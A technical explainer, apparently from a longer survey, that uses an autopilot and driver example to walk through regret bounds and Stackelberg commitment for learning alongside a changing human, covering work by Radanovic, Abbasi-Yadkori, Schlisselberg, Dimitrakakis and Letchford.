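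If the regulariser is entropy, a common choice, the probability of each action is proportional to e^(ε × score). Suppose pulling out beat staying put by 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35 on the last three trips. These margins add up to 1.20, and counting the last one again gives pulling out a lead of 1.55. With ε = 0.5, the odds of pulling out are e^0.775, about 2.2 to 1, so the autopilot pulls out 68% of the time.

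ExpRestart, the simpler of the two algorithms, divides the trips into segments of Γ trips and restarts all the learners at the beginning of each segment. Outdated evidence about the driver therefore can't mislead the learners after the segment in which it was collected.

The restarts are abrupt, though. Suppose each segment has 14 trips, ε is set by the rule the guarantee uses (about 0.52 here), and pulling out scores 0.45 more than staying put on every trip. By the last trip of a segment, the autopilot pulls out 96% of the time. On the next trip it goes back to 50%, for no reason the driver could see. Radanovic and colleagues note that a person might react badly to such jumps. A startled driver might also change habits too fast for the guarantee to apply.

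The second algorithm, ExpDRBias ("experts with double recency bias"), removes the jumps. For each trip, it runs the learning rule on the last trip, the last two, and so on up to the last Γ, then averages the resulting probabilities. The latest trip appears in all of these windows and the oldest in only one, so recent trips count most. In the example, the autopilot settles at pulling out about 84% of the time.

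The average is equivalent to running Γ copies of ExpRestart that restart on different days. Only one copy restarts before any given trip, and its restart changes the autopilot's probabilities by at most 2/Γ in total. The other copies learn as usual, which adds at most 9ε/(1 − e^(−1/ω)) to the change.

### How many trips to remember

A long window gives the learners more evidence, but more of it concerns a driver who has changed. The main theorem of Radanovic and colleagues puts a price on each side. Write c for 1/(1 − e^(−1/ω)), which is close to ω when ω is large, and set the learning rate to ε = Γ^(−1/4). The regret of ExpDRBias is then at most

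A · T · Γ^(−3/4) + 6 · c² · I₂ · ρ₂ · T · Γ

where A depends on the regulariser and the mixing time but not on T.

The first term is the loss from learning. In each window, a learner loses about 1/ε while it moves away from its starting policy, and about Γε³ because the Q-values keep changing. With ε = Γ^(−1/4), both amounts are Γ^(1/4). There are T/Γ windows, so the total loss from learning grows as T · Γ^(−3/4). The second term is the loss from the changing weights, which drift a little further on each trip of a window. This loss grows as Γ² per window, and so as T · Γ over all T trips.

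With ρ₂ = T^(−α), and constants ignored, the two terms are equal when Γ^(−3/4) = T^(−α) · Γ, that is, when Γ = T^(4α/7). Both terms are then T^(1−3α/7). The window cannot be longer than T, a limit it reaches at α = 7/4, and from there on the regret stays at T^(1/4). So the regret grows as T to the power max(1 − 3α/7, 1/4), which is below 1 for every positive α. For 10,000 trips, still ignoring constants:

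| α | Largest change per trip | Window Γ | Average regret per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.1 | about 4 trips | 0.37 |
| 1/2 | 0.01 | about 14 trips | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.0001 | about 193 trips | 0.02 |
| 7/4 | 0.0000001 | all 10,000 trips | 0.001 |

Average regret falls slowly in the middle of this range. At α = 1/2, halving it requires both about 25 times as many trips and a driver who changes five times more slowly.

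If the driver has no influence, the second term is zero and the window can cover all T trips. The regret is then of order T^(1/4), provided ρ₂ is at most about T^(−1/4). The original method of Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour gives T^(1/2). The improvement comes from counting the last trip twice, which helps only because the driver is predictable.

### What the constants do

The figures in the table leave out the factor A, which is very large. Radanovic and colleagues calculate that their bound grows as the sixth power of the mixing time ω, while the bound of Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour grows as the square. At ω = 10, the sixth power is a million. Multiplying by it raises the average regret at α = 1 from 0.02 to about 20,000, but rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no autopilot can lose more than 1 per step. Counting only this factor, the bound at α = 1 becomes informative only after about 10¹⁴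 trips.

Part of the problem is the learning rate, which does not depend on ω. If it were smaller by a factor of ω^(3/2), the same proof would give a first term that grows only as ω^(3/2), and the c² in the second term would matter more. Even with that change, the second term alone is about 13 for 10,000 trips at α = 1, ω = 10 and a window of 193.

A bound like this is only an upper limit, so the algorithms may do far better on a real road. Radanovic and colleagues report no experiments or simulations, so their paper offers no evidence on whether they would.

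A much simpler method has a stronger guarantee in the same setting. Before each trip, the autopilot could compute the best response to the driver it observed on the previous trip, exactly as it would for a stationary driver. Between two consecutive trips, the average reward of any fixed policy changes by at most ρ₂ because the rewards change, and by at most a further c · I₂ · ρ₂ because the car spends its time in different places. Both limits come from the lemmas of Radanovic and colleagues. The previous trip's best response may have become worse by the sum of these amounts, and some other policy may have become better by as much, so on the current trip it is at most 2ρ₂(1 + c · I₂) short of the best.

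Over T trips this adds up to regret of order T^(1−α), which grows more slowly than T^(1−3α/7). The average regret is also small with the constants included. For 10,000 trips, ω = 10 and a driver with full influence, it is at most 0.23 at α = 1/2 and 0.0023 at α = 1.

This method's weakness is that it can change the autopilot's behavior as abruptly as a restart. Pulling out and staying put give the same long-run average reward when the driver allows about 12% of overtakes. If the driver drifted from 11% to 13%, an autopilot that never pulled out would start doing so at every opportunity, whereas ExpDRBias would shift gradually. The learners also keep their advantage over the simple method when there is no influence. At ρ₂ = T^(−1/4), their regret is of order T^(1/4), while the simple method guarantees only T^(3/4).

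### From low regret to a good joint result

External regret is calculated with the driver's actual behaviour held fixed, so an autopilot can have no external regret even when it and the driver perform badly together. Radanovic and colleagues connect regret to how well the two perform together through a condition called smoothness, which they adapt from the study of games between selfish players.

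Let π₁* and π₂* be the best pair of policies for the two together, with average reward η*. The MDP is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for every autopilot policy π₁ and driver policy π₂,

η(π₁*, π₂) ≥ λ · η* − μ · η(π₁, π₂)

On the left, the autopilot plays its part of the best pair while the driver does something else. The condition limits how much worse the driver can make the result by not cooperating, and when λ = 1 and μ = 0 the driver can't make it worse at all.

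An autopilot with low regret earns nearly as much over all trips as π₁* would have earned with the same driver. By smoothness, π₁* would have earned at least λη* per trip, minus μ times the autopilot's actual average reward. Combining these bounds, (1 + μ) times the actual average reward is at least λη* minus the average regret. The pair therefore achieves at least λ/(1 + μ) of the best joint return, less one correction for regret and another for trip length. With λ = 0.9 and μ = 0.2, this share is 75%. The trip-length correction is about 2c(1 + λ/(1 + μ)) divided by the number of steps in a trip. At ω = 10, it is 0.04 for trips of 1,000 steps and 0.37 for trips of 100.

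How strong this guarantee is depends entirely on λ and μ. In the example of the quiet and alerting autopilots, the quiet one earns 1 with a watching driver, the best joint result, but only 0.5 with a drifting one. No choice of λ and μ then guarantees more than half of the best joint result. The autopilot that is always quiet earns exactly half, so the guarantee doesn't rule it out.

Radanovic and colleagues also relate smoothness to influence, for roads where the reward depends only on the state. Their result requires the driver's influence, I₂, to be small compared with η*. The autopilot's influence must also be small, but at least as large as the driver's if both have the same range of policies. For a driver free to follow any policy, at ω = 10, I₂ must be below about 0.024, so the result does not cover such a driver who can also take the wheel, which gives an influence of 1.

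### Drivers who settle down, or lapse now and then

The condition on ρ₂ is unrealistic for some ordinary drivers, because people don't change their habits more slowly when more trips lie ahead. Since ρ₂ is the largest single change, it also stays large for a driver who adjusts sharply in the first week and never again. Responding to the previous trip works better with this driver, because the total loss is proportional to the driver's total change and stops growing once the driver has settled. If the driver never stops changing, the loss per trip doesn't go to zero but may still be tolerable. On the road with the lorry, if the driver changes by 0.01 on every trip, the loss is at most 0.12 per trip.

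Another approach drops the limit on individual changes. *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions* (Jin, 2023) describes an algorithm whose regret is of order √T plus a measure of how adversarial the transitions are. The driver may behave wildly on a few trips, but regret in models of this kind typically grows with the total amount of deviation, as *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (2026) points out. This approach therefore suits a driver with one normal way of driving and occasional lapses, but not one who moves slowly from one habit to another over the years, because such a driver is far from any single habit on a large share of trips. A limit on the change per trip handles that case well.

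### Less information about the road and the driver

The 2019 algorithms also require the whole MDP and, after each trip, the driver's complete policy, including what the driver would have done in states the car never reached. *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) drops both requirements. Its learner doesn't know the transition probabilities and sees neither the other agent's policy nor its actions. The learner then can't achieve low external regret, as was the case with the driver who tossed coins to decide what each lane meant. Earlier work had shown that external regret in this setting must grow at least as fast as the smaller of T and √(2ᴴ · T), where H is the number of steps in an episode.

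Liu and colleagues therefore use a weaker standard. In driving terms, they compare the autopilot's reward with what it could guarantee if, in every state, the driver followed whichever of their past policies was worst for the autopilot. If the driver never changes, regret by this standard equals external regret. Their algorithm's regret is of order √T for a fixed driver and never worse than T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. Between those extremes, it depends on how much the driver's policies vary and how often the driver switches, but the algorithm doesn't need either as an input. If a driver switched policy five times in 10,000 trips, the regret would be about 0.02 a trip, ignoring constants.

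The lower standard can be very low. Suppose the driver allows 75% of overtakes on nine days out of ten and 10% on the tenth. The driver's worst policy is the 10% one, and the autopilot's best response to it is to stay behind lorries, which earns a long-run reward of 0.4. An autopilot that never overtook would therefore fully meet the standard, even though always pulling out would have earned about 0.8 on average.

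### Drivers who react to the autopilot

None of these guarantees accounts for how the driver would have adapted to a different autopilot. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) uses policy regret, which does, for an opponent who may choose each policy in response to all the learner's policies so far. *Online Markov Decision Processes with Non-oblivious Strategic Adversary* (2021) gives an algorithm whose policy regret grows roughly as √T, but its opponent is a strategic learner and changes only the losses. Planning how to steer the driver's learning is a separate problem, and it is hard even when the driver learns slowly by a rule the autopilot knows.

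Radanovic later co-wrote *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024), which models the reaction explicitly. In this model, the environment on each round depends on the current policy and on the previous round's environment. This would fit a driver who needs a few weeks to get used to new software. If the autopilot keeps one policy, the driver eventually settles into a matching habit. Rank and colleagues look for a stable policy, one that is the best response to the habit it produces.

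To find it, the autopilot repeatedly retrains on the driver's latest behaviour. In one variant, it waits several rounds between retrainings so that the driver can settle. In another, called MDRR, it also reuses data from those rounds. These methods can work from samples instead of a known MDP, and MDRR converged faster than the other two in simulations.

The convergence proofs need a regulariser, as in the 2019 algorithms, and here too its weight must be very large. For basic retraining with full knowledge of the current environment, the weight must be of order |S|^(5/2)/(1 − γ)⁴, where γ is the discount factor, and larger still if the environment changes slowly. With 100 states and γ = 0.9, this is about a billion, while the total discounted reward is at most 10, so a policy computed with that weight would hardly respond to the reward.

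A stable policy also need not be a good one. Only the quiet autopilot is stable, but the alerting one earns more reward in the long run. The alerting autopilot is unstable because retraining it on a driver who watches the road would switch the alerts off.

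## A driver who is unpredictable at only a few moments, or an autopilot with only a few policies

An autopilot can cope with a driver who keeps changing abruptly if the designer gives it a short list of policies to choose from, or if the driver is unpredictable at only a few points in each trip, such as when the autopilot hands over control. Either condition keeps the problem small.

### Choosing from a list of driving styles

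Suppose a manufacturer offers five following distances and four alert levels, which makes 20 driving styles, each a complete policy. If the driver changes only between trips, the autopilot can score all 20 styles after every trip. Its average regret after 1,000 trips is then below 0.04, by the standard bound for scoring every policy.

With so few styles, the autopilot doesn't need to see the driver's policy. It can treat the styles like slot machines, trying each one and tracking the rewards. Its regret over T trips with N styles grows roughly as √(N · T), which averages about 0.14 per trip after 1,000 trips, ignoring constants.

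Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues solved a harder version, in which the driver can change at every decision. Each round is now one decision, perhaps a second of driving, and the car starts each round where the previous one ended. Their algorithm adapts Shrinking Dartboard, a method Geulen, Vöcking and Winkler published in 2010. It requires that the driver's changes not depend on what the autopilot does, and that the number of rounds T be known in advance.

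Every style starts with a weight of 1. After each decision, the autopilot learns what the driver would have done in every state at that moment. It then calculates each style's expected loss (1 minus the reward) on that round if the car had used that style from the start, and multiplies the style's weight by (1 − η)^loss. For 20 styles and 10,000 rounds, η is √(ln 20 / 10,000), or about 0.017, so a loss of 0.5 reduces a style's weight by about 0.9%.

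Hedge, the usual learning rule, draws a new style before every decision, with probabilities proportional to the weights. Shrinking Dartboard usually keeps its current style. If that style has just lost 0.9% of its weight, the algorithm keeps it with probability 99.1% and otherwise draws again. This is like a dartboard on which each style's area equals its weight. The areas shrink as the styles lose weight, and the player throws a new dart only when the area under the old one has gone. At any given moment, the probability of each style is still its share of the total weight, but new draws come at least 58 decisions apart on average.

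Frequent switching would make the weights misleading. A style's weight describes an imaginary car that has always used that style, but the real car has used several. Just after a switch, the real car may be somewhere the new style would never have taken it. The algorithm therefore relies on uniform mixing, which means that the effect of the car's starting point must fade at a steady rate, whatever the autopilot and the driver do. The constant τ is the same mixing time as ω. At τ = 2, each decision removes at least 39% of the difference between two starting points, so the real car soon behaves as if it had always used its current style. A driver who could hold the car in one place would violate the assumption, because two cars held in different places would never come together.

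Write |Π| for the number of policies on the list. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues prove that expected regret is at most

(4 + 2τ²) · √(T · ln |Π|) + ln |Π|

The 2τ² term accounts for the after-effects of switching, and the rest comes from finding out which style is best. For 20 styles, τ = 2 and 10,000 decisions, the bound is about 2,080, or 0.21 per decision. At one decision a second, 10,000 decisions take less than three hours of driving. With slower mixing, at τ = 10, reaching the same bound per decision takes about 2.9 million decisions, or 800 hours.

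### When the list contains every policy

A road with 100 states and three actions has 3¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, about 5 × 10⁴⁷. If the list contains all of them, the bound after 10,000 decisions is about 12,700. The autopilot can't lose more than 10,000 in that time, so the bound guarantees nothing. But the average bound per decision falls to 0.21 after about 367,000 decisions, or roughly 100 hours of driving. As on the two-lane road, the obstacle is computation, because the autopilot would have to update 5 × 10⁴⁷ weights after every decision.

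Even this list may leave out the best policy. An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that is deterministic, but Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues point out that this is no longer true when the transition probabilities change. Suppose the car is behind a lorry for two decisions in a row. If it pulls out at the first, the driver seizes the wheel for the rest of the trip. The second is its last chance to get past. Both moments look the same to the autopilot, so a deterministic policy either pulls out too early or never does. A policy that tosses a coin each time has a one-in-four chance of waiting at the first decision and getting past at the second.

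To include policies that choose actions at random, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues spread a fine grid over all possible policies and run the algorithm on the grid points. Reaching an average regret of 0.21 on the same road then takes about 18 million decisions, or 5,000 hours. That much driving is conceivable, but their upper limit on the number of grid points has more than 2,300 digits.

### What a short list costs

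The autopilot's regret is measured against the best policy on the list, which may be a poor one. If every listed policy stays behind lorries, the autopilot can have no regret while earning 0.4 per step. Always pulling out would earn about 0.85 with a driver who allows three overtakes in four.

The autopilot loses less when its list includes a policy close to the best one. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues estimate that the loss per decision is at most τ times the difference between the two policies' action probabilities. If τ = 2 and a listed policy's action probabilities differ from the best policy's by a total of at most 0.1 in every state, the listed policy loses at most 0.2 per decision.

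Lengthening the list requires little extra data. Ten settings with four levels each give about a million styles, which raises the bound at 10,000 decisions only from 0.21 to 0.45 but increases the computation per decision 50,000-fold.

Limiting the driver to a short list of policies helps much less. Liu, Wang and Jin (2022), in *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents*, report that sublinear regret remains computationally hard even if the opponent picks at random from a small, known set of policies and reveals its choice after each episode. An example based on satisfiability, a standard NP-hard problem, shows how this can happen. A road has 100 chances to overtake, and the driver has several hundred moods, each of which is a policy. In each mood, the driver wants the autopilot to do any one of three things, such as pull out at chance 12, stay put at chance 40 or pull out at chance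 71. Once the autopilot does one of them, the driver is content for the rest of the trip, and the trip earns a reward of 1.

Until the driver is content, the autopilot learns only that none of its choices so far has matched a wish. It can't use that to identify the mood in time, so it needs the sequence of 100 choices that satisfies the most moods. Finding that sequence is NP-hard in general, even though there are far fewer moods than the 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences.

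This casts doubt on the efficient algorithm that Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues offered for a small number of distinct maps, because if it worked as claimed for this driver, it would solve an NP-hard problem in polynomial time. The error is probably that the algorithm stores only one value for each place on the road, although the policies it evaluates also depend on how the car got there. The number of moods in this example grows with the length of the road, so the example isn't evidence against an efficient method for a driver with a dozen moods.

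### A driver who is unpredictable only at handovers

Most of a trip can be routine even if the driver is unpredictable at handovers. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses*, by Ofir Schlisselberg, Tal Lancewicki and Yishay Mansour, covers this situation. Each trip has H steps. At a fixed set of Λ steps, the transition probabilities can change arbitrarily from trip to trip. At all other steps they stay the same, though the autopilot doesn't know them at the start. Rewards at every step can change arbitrarily from trip to trip. The autopilot sees only where the car goes and the rewards it receives.

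It doesn't matter how wildly the driver behaves at those Λ steps. But in Jin's approach, a single handover that goes differently on every trip can make the total deviation grow in proportion to the number of trips, which makes the guarantee worthless.

The difficulty is that an unpredictable handover changes how often the car reaches every later state, even if the autopilot's policy stays the same. Schlisselberg and colleagues deal with this by separating the part that changes. Suppose a trip has one handover, and the car is in the right-hand lane just before it with probability 0.6. On Monday, the driver moves a car from the right-hand lane to the left with probability 0.9, and on Tuesday with probability 0.1. From the left-hand lane, the car then makes its exit half the time. The probability of the whole route is

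- Monday: 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.27
- Tuesday: 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.03

The product 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 is the same on both days because it depends only on the autopilot's policy and the routine parts of the road. Schlisselberg and colleagues call this stable part a conditioned occupancy measure. It is the likelihood that the car reaches a state by way of a particular handover outcome, assuming that the handover allows that outcome. The algorithm searches over these measures and treats the driver's 0.9 or 0.1 as part of that day's reward.

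The resulting policy can remember how earlier handovers went, which can be useful because a driver who grabbed the wheel at one handover may be in a mood to do it again. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026) showed in *Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* that sublinear regret is possible even if every step is unpredictable. Schlisselberg and colleagues report that this work compared the learner with policies that use the whole history of the trip, and that the best achievable regret over K trips was about √((SA)ᴴ · K), for S states, A actions and H steps per trip. With ten states, two actions and 30 steps, it would take more than 10³⁹ trips for the average regret per trip to become small.

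If only Λ steps are unpredictable, the exponent depends on Λ instead of H. Regret still grows as √K, but each additional unpredictable step multiplies the number of trips needed to reach the same average. The table gives that multiplier for ten states and two actions, counting only the part of the bound that depends on Λ:

| Autopilot compared with | Unpredictable steps | Growth of regret with Λ | Multiplier for trips |
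|---|---|---|---|
| Policies that remember the trip | anywhere | S^Λ · A^(Λ/2) | 200 |
| Policies that remember the trip | in one block | (SA)^(Λ/2) | 20 |
| Policies that use only the current state | in one block | A^(Λ/2) | 2 |

### How much computing the handovers need

The algorithm for policies that remember the trip runs in time polynomial in S^Λ, A^Λ, H and K. With 100 states, S^Λ is a manageable 10,000 for two handovers but 10²⁰ for ten.

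The smallest multiplier in the table comes from an algorithm that nobody knows how to run efficiently. At the start of the unpredictable block, it picks a plan that gives an action for every state at every step of the block. Each trip gives information about every plan that would have led to the same actions, so the algorithm learns quickly. But there are A^(SΛ) plans. With two actions and a three-step block, that is about a billion plans for ten states and about 10⁹⁰ for 100 states. Schlisselberg and colleagues leave open whether another algorithm could achieve this regret in time polynomial in S, H, K and A^Λ.

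They ask a similar question about an autopilot that sees the driver's complete policy after each trip. Such an autopilot can keep regret to the order of √(H³ · S · K · log A) by scoring all its policies, even if every step is unpredictable. Schlisselberg and colleagues prove that no method can do better. Nobody knows whether an algorithm could achieve the best possible regret in time exponential only in Λ. The parity proof doesn't settle the question, because its driver is unpredictable in nearly every section of the road.

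### When the autopilot doesn't know which moments are unpredictable

All of this assumes the autopilot knows which steps are unpredictable. If it knows only how many there are, Schlisselberg and colleagues run one copy of the algorithm for every possible set of unpredictable steps. With 100 steps, that means 4,950 copies if two are unpredictable and 161,700 if three are. Another learning algorithm selects which copy drives on each trip.

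A copy learns only from the trips on which it drives, so the learner must sometimes pick a copy at random to make sure the right one gets enough data. Regret then grows as K^(2/3) instead of √K, and halving the average regret takes eight times as many trips instead of four times as many. Schlisselberg and colleagues suspect that a method designed for this purpose could do better.

Neither version fits a handover that can happen at any time. A planned handover at a motorway exit might come at about the same point on every commute, but an obstacle could prompt a request for help at any step. Every step in the model would then count as unpredictable, even if the driver takes over only once per trip.

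## A driver who responds to a policy the autopilot has committed to

After a few months with the same autopilot, a driver knows what it does behind lorries and at motorway exits, and has formed habits around it. A designer who can predict those habits can choose the policy that produces the best ones. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg problem. The leader, here the autopilot, commits to a policy, and the follower, the driver, observes it and chooses the response that is best for the driver. The autopilot has to keep to its policy even when departing from it would give a better result, because the driver's habits depend on what the driver expects it to do later.

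This driver is predictable, but how hard the best policy is to compute also depends on whether the driver and the autopilot agree about the road.

### When the driver and the autopilot agree

Suppose the autopilot and the driver have the same reward, believe the same transition probabilities and can see the whole state. The designer can then treat them as a single agent that chooses both actions. If the autopilot has three actions and the driver has four, this agent has 12 joint actions in each state, and standard MDP methods find its best policy. The autopilot commits to its part of that policy. The driver then faces an ordinary MDP, and every best response either follows the rest of the joint policy or does equally well.

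On the road with the lorry, the best joint plan is for the autopilot to pull out and the driver to allow it every time. Being behind the lorry is then worth 8.58, compared with 7.95 when the driver allows three overtakes in four.

Commitment helps a little even here. If the autopilot and the driver chose their policies at the same time, they could choose policies from two different plans and each wait for the other to merge. A driver who already knows the autopilot's policy avoids this by choosing one that fits it.

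### A driver who expects something else

The quiet and alerting autopilots from earlier don't fit this picture. A quiet autopilot earns 1.0 with a watching driver and 0.5 with a drifting one, so a driver who wanted that reward and knew those numbers would watch. The driver drifts, so they must expect something different. Perhaps they think that a quiet autopilot does best when left alone and that chimes mean it needs help:

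| Driver's expected reward | Driver watches | Driver drifts |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet autopilot | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Alerting autopilot | 0.8 | 0.5 |

If the autopilot alerts on every trip, this driver watches and the autopilot actually earns 0.8 per trip. It can do better by committing to alert on a random share p of trips, if the driver has to decide whether to watch before knowing whether the trip will have alerts. The driver expects 0.9 − 0.1p from watching and 1 − 0.5p from drifting, so they watch once p reaches 0.25. The autopilot then actually earns 1 − 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.95 per trip.

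Conitzer and Sandholm showed in 2006 that this method works for any one-off choice with one leader and one follower. For each possible response, a linear program finds the leader's best mix of actions among the mixes that make that response the follower's best. The leader then takes the best of these solutions. This requires only one linear program per response, so the problem is tractable. It becomes NP-hard if the follower could be any of several types with different payoffs, or if there is a second follower.

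At exactly p = 0.25 the driver is indifferent. Letchford, MacDermed and colleagues follow the usual convention that the follower settles ties in the leader's favour (*Computing Optimal Strategies to Commit to in Stochastic Games*, 2012). Without this convention, the autopilot could get arbitrarily close to 0.95 by alerting slightly more often but could not reach it, so there would be no best policy.

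### The helper-AI problem

A trip involves many decisions, and each one changes what comes next. *Multi-View Decision Processes* (Dimitrakakis, Parkes, Radanovic et al., 2017) studies this longer problem and calls it the helper-AI problem. The driver and the autopilot share a reward, but the driver has wrong beliefs about the effects of actions.

The model is an MDP with two tables of transition probabilities. The autopilot's table μ₁ is correct, and the driver's table μ₂ may not be. For a pair of policies, u₁(π₁, π₂) is the expected discounted reward according to μ₁, and u₂(π₁, π₂) is the same quantity according to μ₂. The autopilot looks for the policy π₁ that maximises

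u₁(π₁, B(π₁)), where B(π₁) is the π₂ that maximises u₂(π₁, π₂)

The driver chooses according to their own beliefs, but the real road determines the result. Dimitrakakis and colleagues regard the best response as where a driver's habits settle after a period of adjustment, and don't claim that people actually plan this way.

An intervention game fits a car best. The driver has a null action, which leaves the autopilot in control, and every other action overrides the autopilot. Overriding in state s carries a penalty c(s) for the effort. Without this penalty, the driver might drive the whole way.

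An autopilot could instead assume that the driver's beliefs are correct. Dimitrakakis and colleagues prove that this naive policy falls short of the best joint policy by at most 2d/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor and d is the largest total difference between the two tables for any state and joint action. At γ = 0.95, the value in their experiments, this bound is 800d. The total discounted reward is at most 20, so the bound guarantees nothing unless d is below 0.025, which would mean that the driver misjudges the odds by little more than one percentage point.

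They also give a condition under which knowing the driver's beliefs is sure to help. The autopilot starts from the naive policy and moves partway towards the best response to what the driver actually does, stopping before the driver's response would change. It can move further if the driver strongly prefers their current response or underestimates how much the autopilot's actions matter.

### Why working backwards fails

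The standard way to plan a trip of fixed length is backward induction, which finds the best action for the last step, then for the step before it, and so on. This works in an ordinary MDP because the best way to continue from a state doesn't depend on how the car got there. Backward induction can fail when the driver responds to a policy the autopilot has committed to, because the best way to continue can then depend on how the car reached the state.

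Suppose half of all trips start on open road and half behind a lorry. On open road the autopilot can drive fast, which is worth 10 over the rest of the trip, or at moderate speed, which is worth 8. Staying behind the lorry is worth 6. Driving fast is safe, but the driver believes it ends 60% of the time in an accident, which is worth 0, so they value it at 4. Overriding the autopilot takes 1 off the trip's value behind the lorry and 5 on open road, where taking over at speed is stressful.

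On open road the driver never overrides, because changing to moderate speed would be worth 8 − 5 = 3 to them. Behind the lorry they look ahead. If the autopilot will drive fast after overtaking, letting it pull out is worth 4 and blocking it is worth 6 − 1 = 5, so they block it. The real results are:

| Autopilot's policy on open road | Trip starts on open road | Trip starts behind lorry | Average |
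|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Always moderate | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Moderate after an overtake, otherwise fast | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| Fast with probability 0.75 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Fast with probability 0.75 after an overtake, otherwise always fast | 10 | 9.5 | 9.75 |

(At 0.75 the driver behind the lorry is indifferent, and the table assumes they allow the overtake.)

Backward induction starts with the open road, where fast beats moderate by 10 to 8, and fixes fast as the choice there. With that choice fixed, the driver blocks the overtake at the lorry, and the average is 7.5, the lowest in the table. The best policy chooses a different speed on the same stretch of open road depending on whether the car had to overtake to reach it. Dimitrakakis and colleagues prove with a counterexample of their own that the best policy can depend on history in this way.

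The algorithm uses backward induction anyway, as an approximation. At each state and time step, it solves one linear program for each driver action, as in the one-off problem. Each program finds the autopilot's best mix of actions among those that make that driver action best according to the driver's own beliefs. The algorithm keeps the best of these solutions and moves back one step. This is fast, but the resulting policy chooses what is best in each state as if the past were settled, so it can't include a promise to drive moderately when driving fast would be better for the autopilot.

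A reviewer on the NIPS page for *Multi-View Decision Processes* (2017) objected that the method has no guarantee on how far its policy falls short of the best one, and called the experiments cursory. In the example above, the method's policy does worse than never driving fast.

### What the simulations found

Dimitrakakis and colleagues tested the algorithm in two simulated worlds, with trips of 100 steps. The first is a motorway where faster lanes carry more risk. The human overestimates the chance of an accident, by a factor of 25 in the runs that vary the penalty for overriding, and so prefers a lane slower than the best one. The second is a five-by-five grid where the pair collects food and repairs a shelter that sometimes collapses. Here the human overestimates how often moves go wrong, especially diagonal ones.

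In both worlds, an autopilot that planned around the human's beliefs did considerably better than the naive one, and a little better still when it could randomise. Its advantage shrank when the human's error was small, because there was less to correct, and when overriding carried a high penalty, because the human then tolerated more actions they disagreed with.

When overriding carried only a small penalty, the naive autopilot did worse than one that adopted the human's mistaken beliefs. The car ended up driving the way the human preferred with either autopilot, but the human had to keep overriding the naive one, and each override incurred the penalty.

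These simulated humans best-respond exactly, and the autopilot knows their exact beliefs and costs. An earlier preprint, *Multi-view Sequential Games* (Dimitrakakis, Jarboui and colleagues, 2017), reports simulations in which an AI agent could still be useful with an inaccurate model of the human.

### How hard it is to find the best commitment

Dimitrakakis and colleagues show that solving the problem exactly is NP-hard even when the autopilot and driver share a reward, if their beliefs can differ freely. Their proof is a reduction from games in which the two sides want different things, and it uses differences in beliefs to imitate differences in goals. An outcome that the leader likes and the follower doesn't becomes a gamble between a good state and a bad one, in which the autopilot expects the good state and the driver expects the bad one.

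Letchford and colleagues proved the hardness result, and one of their proofs translates easily into driving. Suppose an autopilot can make various requests of the driver, such as keeping a hand on the wheel in roadworks. Each request has some value to the autopilot and places some burden on the driver. The autopilot can enforce a request by committing to impose the same burden on a driver who refuses, for example by driving very slowly until they comply, so that refusing gains the driver nothing. But if the total burden of the enforced requests exceeds some limit, the driver leaves the autopilot switched off.

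The designer has to choose which requests to enforce. Suppose the limit is 10, and there are three:

| Request | Value | Burden |
|---|---|---|
| Hand on the wheel in roadworks | 10 | 6 |
| Eyes on the road at junctions | 8 | 5 |
| Confirm each lane change | 7 | 5 |

The request about roadworks has the highest value and the highest value per unit of burden, but enforcing it leaves no room for either of the others. The best choice is to drop it and enforce the other two, for a total value of 15. Choosing which requests to enforce is the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable items into a bag with a weight limit, which is NP-hard. Enforcing a request only some of the time does not help, because the driver would then refuse it and take the chance.

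Knapsack is one of the easier NP-hard problems to approximate. Efficient methods can get within 1% of the best value, so this proof doesn't show that a nearly best commitment is hard to find.

Letchford and colleagues use a different proof for an autopilot whose policy depends only on the current state. To get the driver to cooperate at one place, such an autopilot may have to commit to driving a certain way at a later place. To get cooperation somewhere else, it may have to commit to the opposite at that same later place. Since it can't remember which way it came, it has to behave the same in both cases. Choosing commitments that secure cooperation at every such place is the satisfiability problem. A memory of a fixed number of steps doesn't help, because the road in the proof can include an empty stretch long enough for the autopilot to forget which way it came.

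### Telling the driver at the right moment

The autopilot can also signal to the driver what it is going to do. This gains the autopilot nothing in a one-off choice, but it can help over a longer trip. The timing of the signals matters, as an example adapted from Letchford and colleagues shows.

A driver can drive the whole trip manually, which is worth 2 to them and 0 to the autopilot. If they use the autopilot, they reach a junction where they can accept a safe route, worth 1 to them and 2 to the autopilot, or insist on a fast one. If they insist, the autopilot either complies, which is worth 3 to the driver and 0 to the autopilot, or refuses and pulls over, which is worth 0 to both. The autopilot commits to tossing a coin to decide whether to comply.

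- If the driver never learns the result in advance, insisting is worth 1.5 on average, which beats the safe route. But 1.5 is less than 2, so they drive manually.
- If they learn it before setting off, they drive manually whenever the autopilot is going to refuse, and insist on the fast route whenever it is going to comply. The autopilot earns nothing.
- If they learn it just before the junction, they insist on half of the trips and accept the safe route on the other half. That averages 2 for the driver, so a slightly biased coin is enough to make them use the autopilot, which then earns about 1.

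Signals also make the computation easier. In a short summary of this work, *Computing Stackelberg Strategies in Stochastic Games*, Letchford, MacDermed and colleagues list six cases:

| Leader's memory | Without signals | With signals |
|---|---|---|
| None | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| A fixed number of steps | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| The whole history | NP-hard | An algorithm finds approximate solutions |

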